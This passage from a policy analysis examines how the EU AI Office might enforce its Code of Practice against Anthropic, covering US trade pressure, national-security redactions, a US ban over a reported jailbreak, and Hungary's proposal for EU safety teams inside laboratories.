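By September, European leaders were emphasizing restraint more. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced she would invite the leading developers to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The phrase echoes the title of Amodei's essays on slowing down. Days later, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc,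 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

European officials would therefore probably welcome a worldwide delay. They might be much less pleased if Anthropic launched a model in the United States but delayed it in the EU until the filter worked, even though EU law would require that delay. Delaying only in the EU is the cheapest way for Anthropic to comply, but it could revive the complaint that Europeans are shut out.

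That complaint became louder after the June ban. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allies discussing a future in which they cannot count on access to the best models. European countries have since agreed to set up a joint laboratory, with more than €1 billion in initial funding, to reduce their reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Anthropic owes roughly that much in purchase and lease commitments each week, so the laboratory is unlikely to take many of Anthropic's customers soon.

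### American opposition to EU enforcement

The Trump administration objected to the Code as soon as the first companies signed it. Bertuzzi reported that in August 2025 the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That was an exaggeration, since Meta refused to sign and still operates in the EU.

The administration has also used trade threats against EU digital rules more generally:

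- In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.
- In September 2025, he threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology.
- In December 2025, after the Commission fined X €120 million, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. One was Mistral AI, which has also signed the Code.

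The Commission has kept enforcing its rules despite these threats. It fined Google 11 days after Trump's August warning, and in August 2026 the AI Office sent its first requests for information. But political pressure can affect the timing or size of a penalty. The Commission reportedly held back the Google decision for a few days because its trade commissioner was worried about tariff talks.

The US government has meanwhile started to build its own oversight system. A presidential order asks leading developers to share their most advanced models with the government for a cybersecurity review. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reported in July that the administration was due to publish a voluntary framework by 1 August. The administration can now hardly argue that testing models harms innovation, but it could argue that only American testers should test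 American companies' models.

### Redactions for national security

US law could also limit what the AI Office learns from Anthropic. Measure 7.7 of the Code lets a signatory redact its Model Report where the national security laws that apply to the signatory require redaction. For Anthropic, those would presumably include US laws.

US law classifies much of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons, so Anthropic might have to remove test results showing what a model knows about the subject. Export controls could have a similar effect if the US government barred sharing a model's technical details with foreign nationals, who include the AI Office's staff.

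The exception covers only what the law requires Anthropic to withhold, so the company could not use it to hide an embarrassing result or a trade secret. It also does not apply to the Framework, which Anthropic must give the AI Office unredacted. If Anthropic redacted the results for a nuclear safeguard, officials could still see which safeguard the Framework required and ask for other evidence that it worked.

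The AI Office could also demand the missing material under Article 91, because the Code cannot limit a power in the Act. Anthropic might then have to either break US secrecy law or refuse the EU's request. It would almost certainly refuse, since breaking that law carries criminal penalties. The Commission would probably look for a compromise, such as a summary that both governments accept, but negotiating one could take months.

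### Whether the US government would protect Anthropic

The US government might shield Anthropic from EU penalties, because a large fine would take money from an American company and could become an issue in trade talks. A decision against Anthropic would also set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the administration could oppose the decision to protect them, even if it had little sympathy for Anthropic.

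The US government's recent treatment of Anthropic suggests that it has little goodwill toward the company. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Coalition Forms as Ireland Prepares National AI Office* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

The June ban is stronger evidence. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Amazon's chief executive had told the government about a possible jailbreak of the new models. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that less capable models could do the same things. This did not persuade officials, one of whom said the government had imposed the ban only "after begging them for hours to work with us". Nearly 80 cybersecurity experts and executives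 asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best tools away from defenders.

The ban shows how quickly a government can act over a safeguard it considers inadequate. According to Politico, the events leading up to it took 24 hours, whereas the AI Office would need at least nine weeks to order a better filter through its normal procedure. The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use, which EU law barely restricts.

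A ban like this can cost more than many fines. If a new model accounts for 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, as in the six-week example, shutting it off for 19 days would cost about $400 million at October's revenue rate. By the official's account, the government resorted to a legal order because talks had failed, so better relations might have saved Anthropic most of that money.

The administration shut down Anthropic's models over a single jailbreak, so it would be in an awkward position defending the company against an EU order about a failed filter. The administration could still object that the decision belonged to the United States.

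American pressure is therefore more likely to reduce a penalty than to prevent one. If it halved both the chance and the size of the maximum fine in 2027, a fine that had been 40 percent likely would have an expected cost of $160 million instead of $640 million. That is slightly more than the $138 million Anthropic would lose by delaying a release in the EU for six weeks, but far less than the cost of a worldwide delay.

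### Whether support for regulation makes defiance costly

Anthropic has supported regulation so publicly that defying the AI Office might harm it more than it would harm Meta. In 2025, Anthropic said the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, and promised to work with the AI Office to keep it "robust and responsive to emerging technologies". It has since asked governments to take the power to block risky models. If Anthropic ignored a Commission order blocking one of its own models, officials would have good reason to discount its later proposals, and lawmakers who oppose regulation could cite the refusal as proof that even the rules' supporters do not follow them.

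Anthropic has a lot of influence to lose. Von der Leyen has adopted Amodei's language, and a Hungarian minister has cited his ideas to support stricter controls. A company that wants governments to slow its competitors needs them to believe it would accept the same limits.

Although Anthropic supports regulation, it has resisted particular demands. It declined the Parliament's invitation and did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Within days of the release, Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, as Martino Lena notes. In June, Anthropic objected strongly to the US ban but obeyed at once.

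The argument holds for open defiance, such as refusing to withdraw a model after an order, but Anthropic would rarely need to go that far. It could conclude that its other protections make up for a weak filter, explain this politely in the Model Report and answer every question on time. Officials might disagree without concluding that the company had acted in bad faith, and its reputation for caution might earn it the benefit of the doubt. Continuing with a missing safeguard would then do little diplomatic harm unless someone showed that Anthropic had misled officials.

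### Hungary's proposal for safety teams inside laboratories

Hungary wants EU experts to get involved before a company has made such a decision. In October 2026, it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team in an informal discussion paper. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the team's experts would assess the risks while a company is still developing and testing a model. They could intervene if necessary, even slowing or stopping development.

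A team like this would address two of the largest gaps in EU oversight. If a biological-weapons filter failed a test, the team's experts could learn of it that day instead of waiting for the Model Report on the day of release. They could also stop a training run, which the Commission has no clear power to do.

The Hungarian science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the plan in Brussels on 1 December and noted that Amodei had just made similar proposals for independent experts. Tanács thinks companies' voluntary promises are not enough and wants governments to take over. He also urged the EU to go beyond studies and ministerial statements and take concrete measures, which suggests he had not yet secured any.

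Martino Lena considers access necessary but not sufficient. Experts inside Anthropic could see that a filter had failed a test but still have no independent standard for judging the remaining risk unacceptable.

The plan would also need a firmer legal basis, because Article 2(8) exempts most development and testing before release. Anthropic could admit the experts voluntarily, but it could then ask them to leave. The US government could also keep the experts out, because Anthropic develops its models mainly in the United States. Under the June ban, EU experts working in Anthropic's offices would have lost access to Mythos 5 along with the company's own foreign staff.
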